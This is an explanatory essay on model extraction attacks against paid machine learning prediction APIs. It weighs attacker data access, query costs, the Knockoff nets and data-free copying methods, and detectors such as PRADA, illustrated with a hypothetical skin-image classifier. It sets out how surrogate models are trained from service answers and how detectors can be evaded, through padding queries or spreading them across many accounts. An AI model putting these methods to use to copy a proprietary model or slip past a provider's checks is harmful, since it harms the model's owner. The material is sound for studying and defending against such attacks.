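# Estimating what data and access the clients of a machine learning service have when designing its defences

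## What does a client of a machine learning service have, and why must the defender guess?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. A developer feeds a training procedure many inputs with the right outputs, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model reproduces those outputs reasonably well. Companies that have paid for such a model often keep it on their own computers and sell its answers. Customers send inputs over the internet and get outputs back, usually paying per input. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of this business, known as machine learning as a service, to the cost of running one's own model, which used to require hardware, data storage and specialists that few organisations had.

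Most clients only want the model's answers. A few want to copy the model, learn facts about the people in its training data, or get a wrong answer that suits them. The company has to design its defences against those few without knowing who they are or what data and access they have.

### A paid image classifier

Suppose a company sells a skin-image classifier. A client uploads a photograph of skin, and the service returns the most likely of forty conditions, with a confidence score for each. The company trained the model on photographs that dermatologists took in a dozen clinics, with good lenses and even light, and it paid specialists to label every one.

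Clients reach the model through a prediction API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending inputs and receiving the model's outputs. Anyone who can use the API is a client, including attackers, who use it to copy the model, learn about its training data or cause wrong outputs. Suppose the skin company charges the same as Google Cloud does for label detection, which names the things in a picture. *Cloud Vision pricing* lists this as free for the first 1,000 images a month, then $1.50 per thousand up to five million and $1.00 per thousand after that.

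The company sees every photograph that arrives, the account that sent it, the time and the payment. Zhao and colleagues list several measures it can take with this information, including monitoring query patterns, logging, authentication, rate limits and changes to the responses. It can't see the folder the client picked the photograph from, what the client does with the answer, or whether the same person runs other accounts. A medical student testing herself and a competitor collecting free diagnoses could upload the same hundred images, and the company couldn't tell from its logs which was which.

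### Threat models and three kinds of attack

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker is assumed to know, be able to do and want. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses this division into knowledge, capabilities and goal, and the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), broadly does too. Of the six capabilities that NIST lists, four concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the source code, which a client of a finished service does not ordinarily have access to. The client does have the other two, which are altering the inputs that the deployed model receives and querying the model.

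Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the answers its service returns. The copy is called a surrogate model, and the process is usually called distillation when the target is a language model. Model extraction does not include stealing the model file, a distinction that *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) draws explicitly. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports an early demonstration on commercial platforms, in which it took 650 queries and 70 seconds to exactly reproduce a simple classifier that the researchers had set up themselves on Amazon's service.

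Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, here a photograph of somebody's mole, and looks in the model's output for signs that the model was trained on it. A positive result reveals that the person was a patient at one of the dozen clinics.

Evasion means altering an input so that the model gives a wrong output. A clinic that bills an insurer for each mole it removes might change some pixels in a photo of a harmless mole until the classifier reports a melanoma, then attach the report to its claim.

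All three get easier when the attacker can read the model's parameters, which is called white-box access. Access through queries alone is called black-box. A client of the skin company starts with black-box access, but extraction can bring it closer to white-box access. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft, which is copying a model for its commercial value, from reconnaissance, which is copying it to prepare another attack. An attacker doing reconnaissance works out an evasion on the copy, whose parameters it can read, and then tries it on the real service.

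### Five levels of data access

The defender's most consequential guess is about the attacker's data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments on copying models that having data resembling the training set mattered more than the attacker's method of choosing queries. The training distribution, P, is the source of the training data, treated as a probability distribution. For the skin company, P is whatever process led to those patients being photographed with those cameras. Data that looks as if it came from P is in-distribution, and other data is out-of-distribution. An attacker's data falls at one of five levels.

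1. Synthetic data only. The attacker has no photographs and makes images up, from random noise or with a generator program that it trains along the way. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* is a 2025 paper about such an attacker, who also gets nothing back except the top label and tries to keep the number of queries low.
2. Unrelated real data. The attacker has photographs of cars, kitchens and dogs, for instance from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 everyday categories. Knockoff nets, a copying attack that Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, examined, starts here.
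3. Data for the same task. These are skin photographs from websites, textbooks and public research collections, of other patients and through other lenses.
4. Unlabelled data from P. The attacker has photographs from the same clinics, or from clinics with the same equipment and the same sort of patients, but no diagnoses.
5. Some of the actual training records. A former clinic employee kept a folder, or the company trained partly on a public dataset that anyone can download.

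Researchers have no agreed scale for the attacker's data. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a review of 164 black-box evasion attacks on image classifiers, sorts that data by its overlap with the target's (none, partial or complete). Its "complete" category covers both the fourth and fifth levels, which is too coarse for membership inference, an attack on individual records. The review also treats quantity separately from quality, which matters because a million mediocre photographs might train a decent surrogate when a handful of perfect ones will not.

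Suya and colleagues think the most relevant practical case is an attacker who has plenty of somewhat similar data but cannot sample from P itself. By their classification, none of the attacks they reviewed assumes this case. Atli and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that defenders cannot realistically count on attackers lacking unlabelled data, because public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply it from any domain. In their view, the plausible attacker to plan for knows P approximately and has a large unlabelled collection.

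The two positions are probably about different services. If a model recognises everyday objects, data from the open web comes close to P. If it was trained on patient photographs from a dozen clinics, medical confidentiality protects those photographs, and a diligent scraper would get no further than the third level unless something leaked. The owner may also simply have far more data than the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues considered an attacker who had part of a public set of 1.3 million images, while the model's owner had trained it on a billion proprietary ones.

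### Inputs, budget, responses and accounts

The defender also does not know how much of the input a client controls. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, where the client supplies exactly the numbers that the model processes, from indirect ones, where the service first converts the client's raw input in a way the client may not know. If the skin company accepts any image file, a client controls nearly every pixel. If it accepts only pictures that its own phone app has taken, cropped and compressed, an attacker has to work through the app or bypass it.

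The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can afford or is allowed to send. It trades off against data, and Shafran and colleagues give a worked example with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures that cost practically nothing to collect and about $2,400 to label. One attack that uses only synthetic images needs 20 million queries. Copying beats labelling, then, only if a query costs less than

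$$\frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00012.$$

At Google Cloud's listed prices, the 20 million queries would cost about $22,500, more than nine times the labelling bill. An attacker who already has 3,000 of the right pictures would pay a total of three dollars at those prices, and would break even with labelling at 80 cents a query. A price that makes the attack too expensive for the first attacker may therefore barely affect the second, so the company has to guess which pictures its clients have before it can tell what its prices protect.

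The detail of the response is different in that the company sets it. A service can return only the top label, the scores of the few likeliest labels, or the scores of all forty. What the company has to guess is how much an attacker gains from the extra numbers, and for simple models the answer is a great deal. Logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, returns the confidence

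$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}.$$

The log-odds of that score are $\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w\cdot x+\beta$, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and offset $\beta$. With $d$ input features there are $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to determine them. Tramèr and colleagues also succeeded against models that returned only labels, but for some model types they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

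Limits per account work as intended only if each person has one account. Under the price list above, a client could open a hundred accounts and send 100,000 photographs a month for free, provided nobody connected the accounts to them. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Atli and colleagues doubt that a provider would notice a widely spread one. They say that charging every client upfront for 100,000 queries or more would make the attack uneconomic, but would also shut out honest clients who can't pay.

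### Why there are three distributions

The skin company's honest clients send some images that P doesn't describe. They don't own clinic cameras, so they photograph themselves in bathrooms at night, with a thumb in the frame, and they occasionally upload a picture of a tattoo or a dog's ear. The honest-client distribution, B, describes everything they send. B overlaps with P, since the service would be useless otherwise, but it is wider and messier.

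Q is the attacker's query distribution, the distribution of the inputs that an attacker sends. Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker by the in-distribution data it can draw on, the out-of-distribution data it can draw on, and the policy by which it picks queries from the two. Q results from all three, so the attacker's data limits Q, but the attacker still chooses it and can change it later. An attacker with real clinic photographs may mix in random pictures because they are easy to get, and one who suspects a filter may try to look like an ordinary customer by bringing Q close to B.

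The company has a large sample of P, its training set. It never gets a clean sample of B, because its logs hold inputs drawn from the mixture $(1-a)B + aQ$, where $a$ is the unknown share of hostile inputs. It has no separate sample of Q unless it has caught an attacker.

This matters as soon as the company builds a detector, a filter that flags suspicious inputs. Two numbers describe its quality. The true-positive rate is the share of hostile cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags by mistake:

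$$\text{TPR} = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{flag}], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr_{x\sim B}[\text{flag}].$$

If the filter flags 900 of 1,000 hostile photographs and 200 of 10,000 honest ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Neither formula includes P, the one distribution the company knows well, but developers usually assume that honest queries follow it. When Atli and colleagues tested their own detector, they used held-out images from the model's dataset to represent honest clients and ImageNet pictures to represent the attacker. This is a reasonable start in a laboratory, but the resulting rates apply to a live service only as far as B resembles P and Q resembles ImageNet.

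### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the skin company assumes attackers have less access than they do. It expects attackers at the second level, so it installs a filter that rejects anything unlike skin. A competitor with 50,000 skin photographs from the web gets past the filter, pays about $74 and trains its surrogate. The company may never find out that its defence failed, because the surrogate is trained on someone else's computer and the queries looked like an ordinary customer's.

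Now suppose the company assumes too much, and imagines that every attacker has clinic photographs and thousands of accounts. Shafran and colleagues argue that a defence can stop an attacker who knows exactly which inputs matter only by also spoiling the model's answers on those inputs, which are the ones that honest clients pay for. So the company blurs its confidence scores, caps uploads and demands identity documents. If the imagined attacker doesn't exist, honest clients get a worse service in exchange for protection that nobody needed. This mistake is hard to notice too, because clients who give up seldom say why. Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed 271 practitioners, think that academic researchers tend to make this second mistake.

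They also give the rule that a defence is worth having only if it costs less than the damage from the attack multiplied by the attack's likelihood. Suppose a copy of the model would cost the skin company $1 million, and stricter limits would drive away $50,000 of business a year. Even if the limits stopped copying completely, they would be worth having only if the chance of a successful copy without them were above 5% a year. That chance depends on what attackers have, which the company has to guess.

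A single threat model can overestimate clients in some ways and underestimate them in others. The original threat model for Knockoff nets, as Atli and colleagues describe it, gives the attacker unlimited queries and a complete list of scores, but no knowledge of what the model is for. For a service that charges by the image, returns a few top scores and advertises its purpose on its home page, this overestimates the queries and scores an attacker can get and underestimates the data it may have. A company that planned around this threat model could end up capping the uploads of honest clients while a competitor with a folder of skin photographs stayed well under the cap.

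## How much does data like the training set help someone copy a model?

In 2019, Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz reported that their copying attack, Knockoff nets, could copy classifiers of birds, retinas and everyday objects using pictures unrelated to those tasks. If that were true of models in general, a company could stop estimating what data its clients have and assume that any client with enough queries can copy the model.

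### Copying with unrelated pictures

The attacker in Knockoff nets doesn't need to know what the model's output classes mean. Atli and colleagues describe the attack in four steps.

1. The attacker collects a large number of ordinary photographs, in practice a sample of ImageNet.
2. It sends each photograph to the prediction API and stores the complete list of scores. A bird classifier that receives a picture of a teapot still returns a score for each of its 200 species.
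3. It downloads a pretrained network, meaning one that somebody else has already trained on a large public collection.
4. It continues to train that network (this is called fine-tuning) until the network gives roughly the stored scores for the stored photographs.

A species classifier's scores for a picture of a teapot still show how shapes and colours affect its output, even though no species is correct. The attacker collects a great many of these scores.

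Atli and colleagues repeated the attack on five classifiers. They built each by fine-tuning ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, and queried it with 100,000 ImageNet pictures. The copies also started from a pretrained ResNet-34. A second test compared an attacker who receives every score with one who receives only the top label.

| Model | Accuracy of the original | Copy, main test | Copy, second test, all scores | Copy, second test, top label only |
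|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech, 256 classes) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds (CUBS, 200 classes) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retina images (5 classes) | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The main test largely confirms the 2019 results. Four of the five copies reached more than 90% of the original's accuracy, and the retina copy reached 75%. Shared subject matter explains only part of this. ImageNet contains 42% of the object categories, 1% of the bird species and no traffic signs, yet the traffic-sign copy did as well as the object copy. Unrelated pictures worked worst for grading retina photographs, which is the task closest to the skin company's.

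### What weakened the attack

When the bird classifier returned only its top label, the copy's accuracy fell from 0.71 of the original's to 0.23. The size of the drop is more informative than the final figure, because the 0.71 was already well below the 0.91 of the main test. Atli and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of classes, because a single label out of 200 leaves out much more than a single label out of five. This explanation fits the retina and traffic-sign models, which lost little, but not the CIFAR-10 model, which has ten classes and lost 17 points. Commercial services at the time returned more than one label but far fewer than all of them. Clarifai returned its ten most likely labels and Google Cloud Vision up to twenty, out of more than 10,000.

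The copy also did worse when the company had trained its model from scratch instead of starting from a pretrained network. Atli and colleagues trained a five-layer traffic-sign model and a nine-layer CIFAR-10 model this way, and the copies recovered only 0.59 and 0.73 of the originals' accuracy. A mismatch between the two networks did not by itself cause this, since copies still recovered 0.92 and 0.87 when the original was a fine-tuned ResNet-34 and the attacker used a pretrained VGG16.

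The choice of pictures mattered most. Atli and colleagues tried querying the other four models with retina photographs, and the copies scored between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even with ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 model labelled few pictures "horse" or "deer", so the copy had few examples of either to learn from, and it recognised 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the original. "Unrelated" data therefore has to be varied enough to produce every label the model can give.

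Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tested closeness more directly. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy, using three other public datasets. Pictures from CIFAR-100 gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers from SVHN gave at best 66.6%, and handwritten digits gave 37.2%. CIFAR-100 has different categories from CIFAR-10, but both come from the same larger collection of tiny web images. An attacker's pictures can apparently show the wrong subjects and still be close to P (the training distribution) if they come from the same source as the training data.

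Similarity to the training data mattered much less for an easy task. Truong and colleagues used only random inputs to copy a model that reads house numbers, and the copy was over 84% accurate.

### Copying with no pictures at all

Truong and colleagues then dropped the attacker's dataset altogether. In data-free extraction the attacker trains two networks at once: the copy, $S$, and a generator, $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into an image. Each generated image goes to both the service and the copy. The attacker measures how far apart the two answers are, adjusts the copy to shrink the difference, and adjusts the generator to enlarge it. The generator thus keeps producing images on which the copy is still wrong. If $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the raw scores of the service's model and the copy for class $i$, the attacker is solving

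$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_i \left|v_i(G(z))-s_i(G(z))\right|\right].$$

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how a small change to an image would change the disagreement between the copy and the service. It can calculate the copy's contribution exactly, but to estimate the service's contribution it has to send the service slightly altered versions of the image and compare the answers, which takes extra queries.

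The method recovered 0.99 of the original model's accuracy on house numbers with 2 million queries, and 0.92 on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, or 400 for every picture in the original training set. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) still describes 20 million as a common setting for CIFAR-10, and reports fairly small gains above 10 million. *CaBaGe* (2024) reports matching the best earlier label-only result with 6.32 million queries, 21% fewer than before. Those queries would still cost about $8,800 at Google Cloud's listed image prices, more than three times the price of having CIFAR-10 labelled by hand.

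### Varying the attacker's share of the training data

These attacks differ in their data, query budgets and methods of choosing queries, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Shafran and colleagues tried to separate the three. Their simplest attacker has a random share of the actual training records and sends only those to the service. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 10% of the records trained a copy with 79.21% accuracy, and one with 50% reached 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the original model. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, copies made with the same shares reached 77.85% and 81.94%, compared with 83.64% for the original.

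Those figures don't show the effect of the data alone, because the attacker with 50% of the training set also sends five times as many queries. So Shafran and colleagues also fixed the number of queries at the size of the training set, which is 50,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, and let attackers use other inputs once their own records ran out. An attacker with 10% of the records who used random images for the rest reached 82.56%. Those 45,000 extra queries added about three points, while 20,000 more training records would have added about thirteen.

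Random images were the least useful filler. An attacker with 1% of the records reached 75.33% by using house-number photographs from another dataset for the rest, compared with 47.24% using random images. Extra out-of-distribution queries helped less as the attacker's own data grew. They improved the accuracy of an attacker with 1% of the records by up to 50%, and that of an attacker with half the records by at most 1.4%.

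Out-of-distribution queries, such as photographs of house numbers sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles, help an attacker copy a model only because the model happens to behave in related ways inside and outside P. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary between two classes is the line $y=\alpha x$, where only the stretch from $x=20$ to $x=80$ matters. One number describes the whole line, so a query far outside the stretch is as informative as one inside it. If the owner uses a different line beyond each end of that stretch, an attacker who doesn't know which stretch matters has to work out five numbers instead of one. With two different lines at each end, the attacker has to work out nine.

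In a test of this on real models, the service returned its real answer only when the classifier's confidence was above a threshold. Otherwise it returned a made-up answer, which looked like an ordinary list of scores and stayed consistent for similar inputs but had nothing to do with the real one. On CIFAR-10, attackers who sent extra queries then did about as well as attackers who sent only their training records, or worse. Attackers with the fewest records lost the most. Even data-free extraction with 20 million queries became less effective.

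The effect was weaker on the language task when the attacker used Wikipedia sentences or real words in random order. Such text shares most of its common words with the training data, and the classifier still made confident predictions on it. Text that seems out-of-distribution to a person may not be out-of-distribution for the model.

Shafran and colleagues present the switch as a way of measuring, and say explicitly that they are not proposing it as a defence. It made the service considerably worse for honest clients. With a threshold of 75% and the classifier's confidences scaled down, the switch gave made-up answers to 7.4% of ordinary test pictures, and accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4%. Accuracy fell to 84.1% with a threshold of 90%, and to 60.4% with a threshold of 95%.

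### What the attacker gets from the service

An attacker with training records but no labels still needs the service to label them. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the same records with three kinds of answer: the service's full scores, its top label, and the true label from the dataset. The three copies were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed, so the service was about as useful to the attacker as a hired labeller would have been.

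The bird classifier seems to contradict this, because it became much harder to copy once it returned only labels. The difference is probably in the attackers' data. Atli and colleagues' attacker had ImageNet pictures, and hiding the scores hinders attackers most when their data is worst. In Shafran and colleagues' own tests, an attacker with 1% of the records and random images for the rest gained 20.8 points from seeing full scores instead of only labels, while one with 10% gained only 1.25 points.

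One weakness of this experiment is that Shafran and colleagues measure an attacker's knowledge of P by its share of the actual training records, so they use the fifth level of data access as a proxy for the fourth. They expect other data from P to work about equally well, which may be right for the accuracy figures but is a less safe assumption for the comparison of labels. A network usually classifies nearly all of its own training records correctly and with high confidence, so for those records the full scores, the top label and the true label are almost the same. An attacker with new photographs from the same clinics would also receive some wrong or uncertain answers, and training on the three kinds of label might then produce somewhat different copies.

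The labelling result also changes how to read the cost comparison. Copying pays, on Shafran and colleagues' account, if

$$n_a(p_a+c_a) < n(p+c),$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures the owner used, $p$ the price of labelling one and $c$ the cost of collecting one, and $n_a$, $p_a$ and $c_a$ are the same quantities for the attacker. For CIFAR-10, $c$ is practically zero and $p$ is Amazon's price of 4 cents, which is where the break-even prices of $0.00012 a query (for 20 million synthetic images) and 80 cents (for 3,000 of the real pictures, a random 5%) come from.

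The 80-cent figure is too generous to the attacker who has real pictures, because it ignores how accurate the copies are. With 10% of the records, the copy is 79.21% accurate, so with 5% it will presumably be worse, while the data-free attack reaches about 88%. And if true labels work as well as the service's answers, the attacker could have its 3,000 pictures labelled at Amazon for $120, or 4 cents each, and would have no reason to pay the service more than that per query.

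Shafran and colleagues conclude that copying is often no cheaper than hiring labellers, but this depends on what the service charges. At Google Cloud's $1.50 per thousand images, a query costs 0.15 cents, about a twenty-seventh of Amazon's price for a label. They make an exception for medical services, because medical labels cost more. If a competitor of the skin company had good photographs but no dermatologists, it would save a lot by copying the model.

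### Models built on public pretrained networks

Most of these results date from 2019 to 2023, and the networks that anyone can download have improved since. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) gave their attacker ViT-L/16, a large image network pretrained on 14 million pictures. The attacker could query the target with only 5,000 random ImageNet pictures and received only the top label for each. The target, a CIFAR-10 classifier built on the same public network, had 97.61% accuracy, and the copy reached 94.53%.

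The attacker's network explains much of this. Atli and colleagues' label-only attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet pictures to a fine-tuned ResNet-34 and got a copy with 53.6% accuracy. Raj and Varma also attacked a fine-tuned ResNet-34, whose accuracy was 97.41%, and their copy reached 94.74% with a twentieth of the queries. The two set-ups differ in other details, but a network already trained on 14 million pictures needs little further training to tell a cat from a truck. A strong public network can apparently make up for poor data when the task is common.

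On harder tasks, the copy was still much less accurate than the original. It reached 59.03% against the original's 87.39% on 67 kinds of indoor scene, and 62.83% against 94.13% on the 256 Caltech object classes. The small query budget may explain these gaps as much as the data does. After setting some queries aside for tuning, the attacker had 4,500 labelled pictures to learn from, fewer than 18 per object class.

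Raj and Varma conclude that companies must choose between accuracy and protection, because models built on strong public networks are easier to copy. They measure agreement, the share of test pictures on which the copy and the original give the same answer. Agreement was 94.28% for the CIFAR-10 classifier built on ViT-L/16 and 73.20% for one built on ResNet-18, a smaller network. But the ResNet-18 classifier was only 80.74% accurate, and its copy was more accurate, at 82.97%. The two disagreed largely where the original was wrong, and few attackers would want to copy those mistakes. An attacker preparing an evasion attack might, because the attack needs a surrogate that is wrong on the same inputs.

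Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found the same pattern. One of their copies reproduced 98% of the original's correct answers and 51% of its errors. They also ran the comparison that bears most directly on the attacker's data. It tested three kinds of picture with the same query budget for each, and the original returned only its top label. The original was a CIFAR-10 classifier built on a pretrained ResNet-34, with 97.14% accuracy. The copies started from a pretrained ResNet-18.

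| Attacker's pictures | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 itself | 82.56% | 88.73% | 92.07% | 95.39% |
| Same task (CINIC-10) | 73.20% | 83.81% | 86.13% | 91.44% |
| Generated | 66.83% | 71.97% | 70.46% | 73.81% |

A thousand of the original pictures helped nearly as much as 5,000 other pictures for the same task, and more than 45,000 generated ones did. The gap between the top two rows narrows to about four points as the budget grows. But CINIC-10 began as an extension of CIFAR-10, so it is probably closer to P than most same-task collections would be. The skin company shouldn't assume that photographs from websites would substitute for its clinic photographs this well.

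Training the target model from scratch had hindered Atli and colleagues' attacker, but it gave no protection here. With 45,000 of the original pictures, the attacker made a copy that gave the same answer as a from-scratch ResNet-34 on 93.4% of test pictures, close to the ResNet-34's own accuracy. Like hiding scores, training from scratch seems to have hindered only an attacker with unrelated data.

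The generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Oliynyk and colleagues call this attack data-free, and it needs far fewer queries than the earlier kind. When the attacker also chose which pictures to send, 10,000 queries produced copies with more than 75% accuracy. But Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous number of real photographs, and the attacker has to know the task to prompt it for suitable pictures, whereas Truong and colleagues' generator started from noise. The older method can also reach higher accuracy, since two label-only attacks with 8 million queries reached 84.51% and 87.93%.

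An attacker who works only with generated pictures may not notice that its copy is poor. The copy in the last column of the table scored 97.74% when tested on more generated pictures but 73.81% on real ones. The attacker with CINIC-10 underestimated its copy, which scored 77.50% on the attacker's own test when the true figure was 91.44%.

Researchers have studied attackers with data for the same task the least. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers and found that 18% used such data, 33% used original training data and 49% used unrelated pictures. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a separate review by Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), warns that the field has no standard way of evaluating these attacks, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. An attack's name is also a poor guide to the data the attacker has. For example,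 *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff nets, but its attacker holds a fifth of the dataset that the original model's training records came from, which is the fourth level of access.

Neither Raj and Varma nor Oliynyk and colleagues tested medical pictures in these experiments, so the closest result for the skin company is still Atli and colleagues' retina classifier. There, an attacker with 100,000 everyday photographs made a copy with three quarters of the original's accuracy. A competitor today would probably do better, because it would start from a stronger public network and could add skin photographs from the web.

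## Can a service recognise an attacker by the inputs it receives?

Copying a model usually takes thousands of queries, all of which the service receives. If they look different from what honest clients send, the company can block the sender or return useless answers without knowing anything else about the sender. Several detectors that work this way did very well in published tests. However, each depends on an assumption about the attacker's data, which usually excludes attackers who have pictures for the same task or from the training distribution, P. Those attackers tend to make the best copies.

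### Distances between one client's queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector that measures only how far each picture lies from the same client's earlier pictures, regardless of what the pictures show. They designed it for attackers who have a few real pictures and make up the rest. In one such attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, the attacker sends 100 real digits and trains a rough copy of the classifier on the answers. The attacker then changes the brightness of every pixel in every picture by a fixed amount, in whichever direction most increases the copy's error, sends the altered pictures and retrains the copy. Each round doubles the number of pictures. Because the change is fixed, the altered pictures all lie at nearly the same distance from their originals.

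An honest client's pictures shouldn't have this regularity. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between honest queries to be distributed similarly. PRADA checks for this pattern in five steps.

1. For each new picture, the detector looks up the class that the model assigned and finds the closest of the client's stored pictures in that class.
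2. It adds the distance between the two to a list that it keeps for the client.
3. Once the list has more than 100 entries, it drops those more than three standard deviations from the average.
4. It calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the distances depart from a bell curve.
5. If the statistic falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm.

With a threshold of 0.96, the digit classifier's detector caught two attacks of this kind after 120 and 130 queries, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, where the attackers started with more real pictures, most alarms came after 430 to 550 queries. On both classifiers, the alarms came shortly after the attacker ran out of real pictures and started sending synthetic ones. An attacker with enough real pictures never has to switch. Juuti and colleagues say that the attacks known to them assumed a shortage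 of real pictures, which was reasonable in 2018. A Knockoff nets attacker, however, uploads a ready-made photo collection.

The paper tests honest clients more thoroughly than most later work does. Besides pictures from the models' own datasets, its simulated clients sent American postal digits, Belgian traffic signs and random noise, none of which caused many false alarms. Pictures from an approaching car were harder to handle. A car photographs the same sign 30 times as it gets closer, so distances are small within a series and large between one sign and the next, and they no longer follow a bell curve. One attack on the traffic-sign model used larger pixel shifts and went undetected at 0.87, the threshold that avoided all false alarms. A threshold of 0.94 caught it after 440 queries but also produced many false alarms on the car sequences.

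An attacker who knows how PRADA works can send extra pictures just to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten extra queries for each useful one. On the digit model, 1,600 useful queries needed 14,274 extra ones. The real number may be higher, because they calculated it from the distances alone and several simple ways of making suitable pictures failed. They concede that an attacker can also defeat the detector by dividing the queries among enough accounts.

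### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, judge each query separately and don't block anyone. Their defence relies on the claim that all existing attacks send out-of-distribution inputs. If the model's highest score for a picture is above a threshold, the client gets the real scores. Otherwise, the service treats the picture as out-of-distribution and gradually switches to the scores of a second network trained to be wrong. They also train the main model to spread its scores evenly on a set of unrelated pictures, so that unfamiliar inputs fall below the threshold more reliably.

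The attacker then trains its copy on many false labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defence lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest clients fell by less than 0.5%. On a set of flower pictures, the copy's accuracy fell to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that slightly distorted every answer. The protected model was about equally accurate under both defences.

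To show that attackers and honest clients differ, the researchers compared a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on three sets of queries. Held-out CIFAR-10 test pictures represented honest clients, while CIFAR-100 pictures and synthetic pictures represented two attackers. The model was less confident about both attackers' pictures. The comparison includes no attacker with CIFAR-10-like pictures, because the researchers define an attacker as someone who lacks enough of these pictures. They acknowledge that an attacker with a labelled sample from P could simply train its own model. An attacker at the fourth level fits neither case, because it has the pictures but no labels.

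The confidence threshold also affects honest clients unevenly, because a model gives low scores to difficult pictures as well as unrelated ones. If the skin company used this defence, a client with an ambiguous mole would be more likely than others to get a deliberately false diagnosis, and nothing in the answer would reveal it. False answers can also be used to mark a model so that its owner can recognise copies. Atli and colleagues object to this use because services such as malware detection can't accept false answers. Their objection applies at least as strongly to medical advice.

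### A filter trained on everyday photographs

Atli and colleagues trained a separate filter to check queries before they reach the model. They replaced the last layer of ResNet-101, a network pretrained on ImageNet, with a simple classifier that separates the model's training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet pictures. They tested the filter using the model's test pictures as honest queries and 10,000 other ImageNet pictures as the attacker's queries.

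| Protected model | Attacker's pictures flagged (TPR) | Honest pictures flagged (FPR) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% | 98 points |
| Retina images | 99% | 1% | 98 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% | 92 points |
| Birds | 93% | 7% | 86 points |
| Objects (Caltech) | 63% | 44% | 19 points |

The results barely changed when the attacker used OpenImages, another large collection of everyday photographs, so the filter had learned more than the quirks of ImageNet. On Caltech, whose everyday objects overlap heavily with ImageNet's, the filter correctly passed only 56% of honest clients' pictures. Two of three existing methods for spotting out-of-distribution pictures did better, catching 87% and 88% of the attacker's pictures when set to pass the same 56%. But a company could hardly reject 44% of its honest clients' pictures, and when Atli and colleagues set the three methods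 to pass 95% of them, none caught more than 13% of the attacker's.

Atli and colleagues then considered an attacker with a large unlabelled collection close to P. They write that the share of honest clients' pictures that the filter correctly passes "would clearly drop to 50%", and that every detector of out-of-distribution inputs has this limitation. They argued for the 50% figure without running the filter against such an attacker. The limitation follows from a short calculation, which also shows that 50% is only one possible outcome.

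### The best any filter can do

Suppose a filter flags every input in some set $A$. Its true-positive rate is then $Q(A)$, the share of the attacker's queries that fall in $A$, and its false-positive rate is $B(A)$, the same share for honest queries. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the shares that they give to any one set. Therefore

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=Q(A)-B(A)\;\le\;\max_{S}\left|Q(S)-B(S)\right|=\mathrm{TV}(Q,B).$$

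A filter that flags some inputs at random can't do better, because it is an average of filters that don't.

For example, suppose 90% of the skin company's honest pictures and 60% of an attacker's show skin, and nothing else distinguishes the two sets. The total variation distance is 0.3. A filter that flags every picture without skin catches 40% of the attacker's pictures and 10% of the honest ones, a difference of 30 points. No filter can achieve a larger difference, so catching more of the attacker's pictures would also mean flagging more honest ones.

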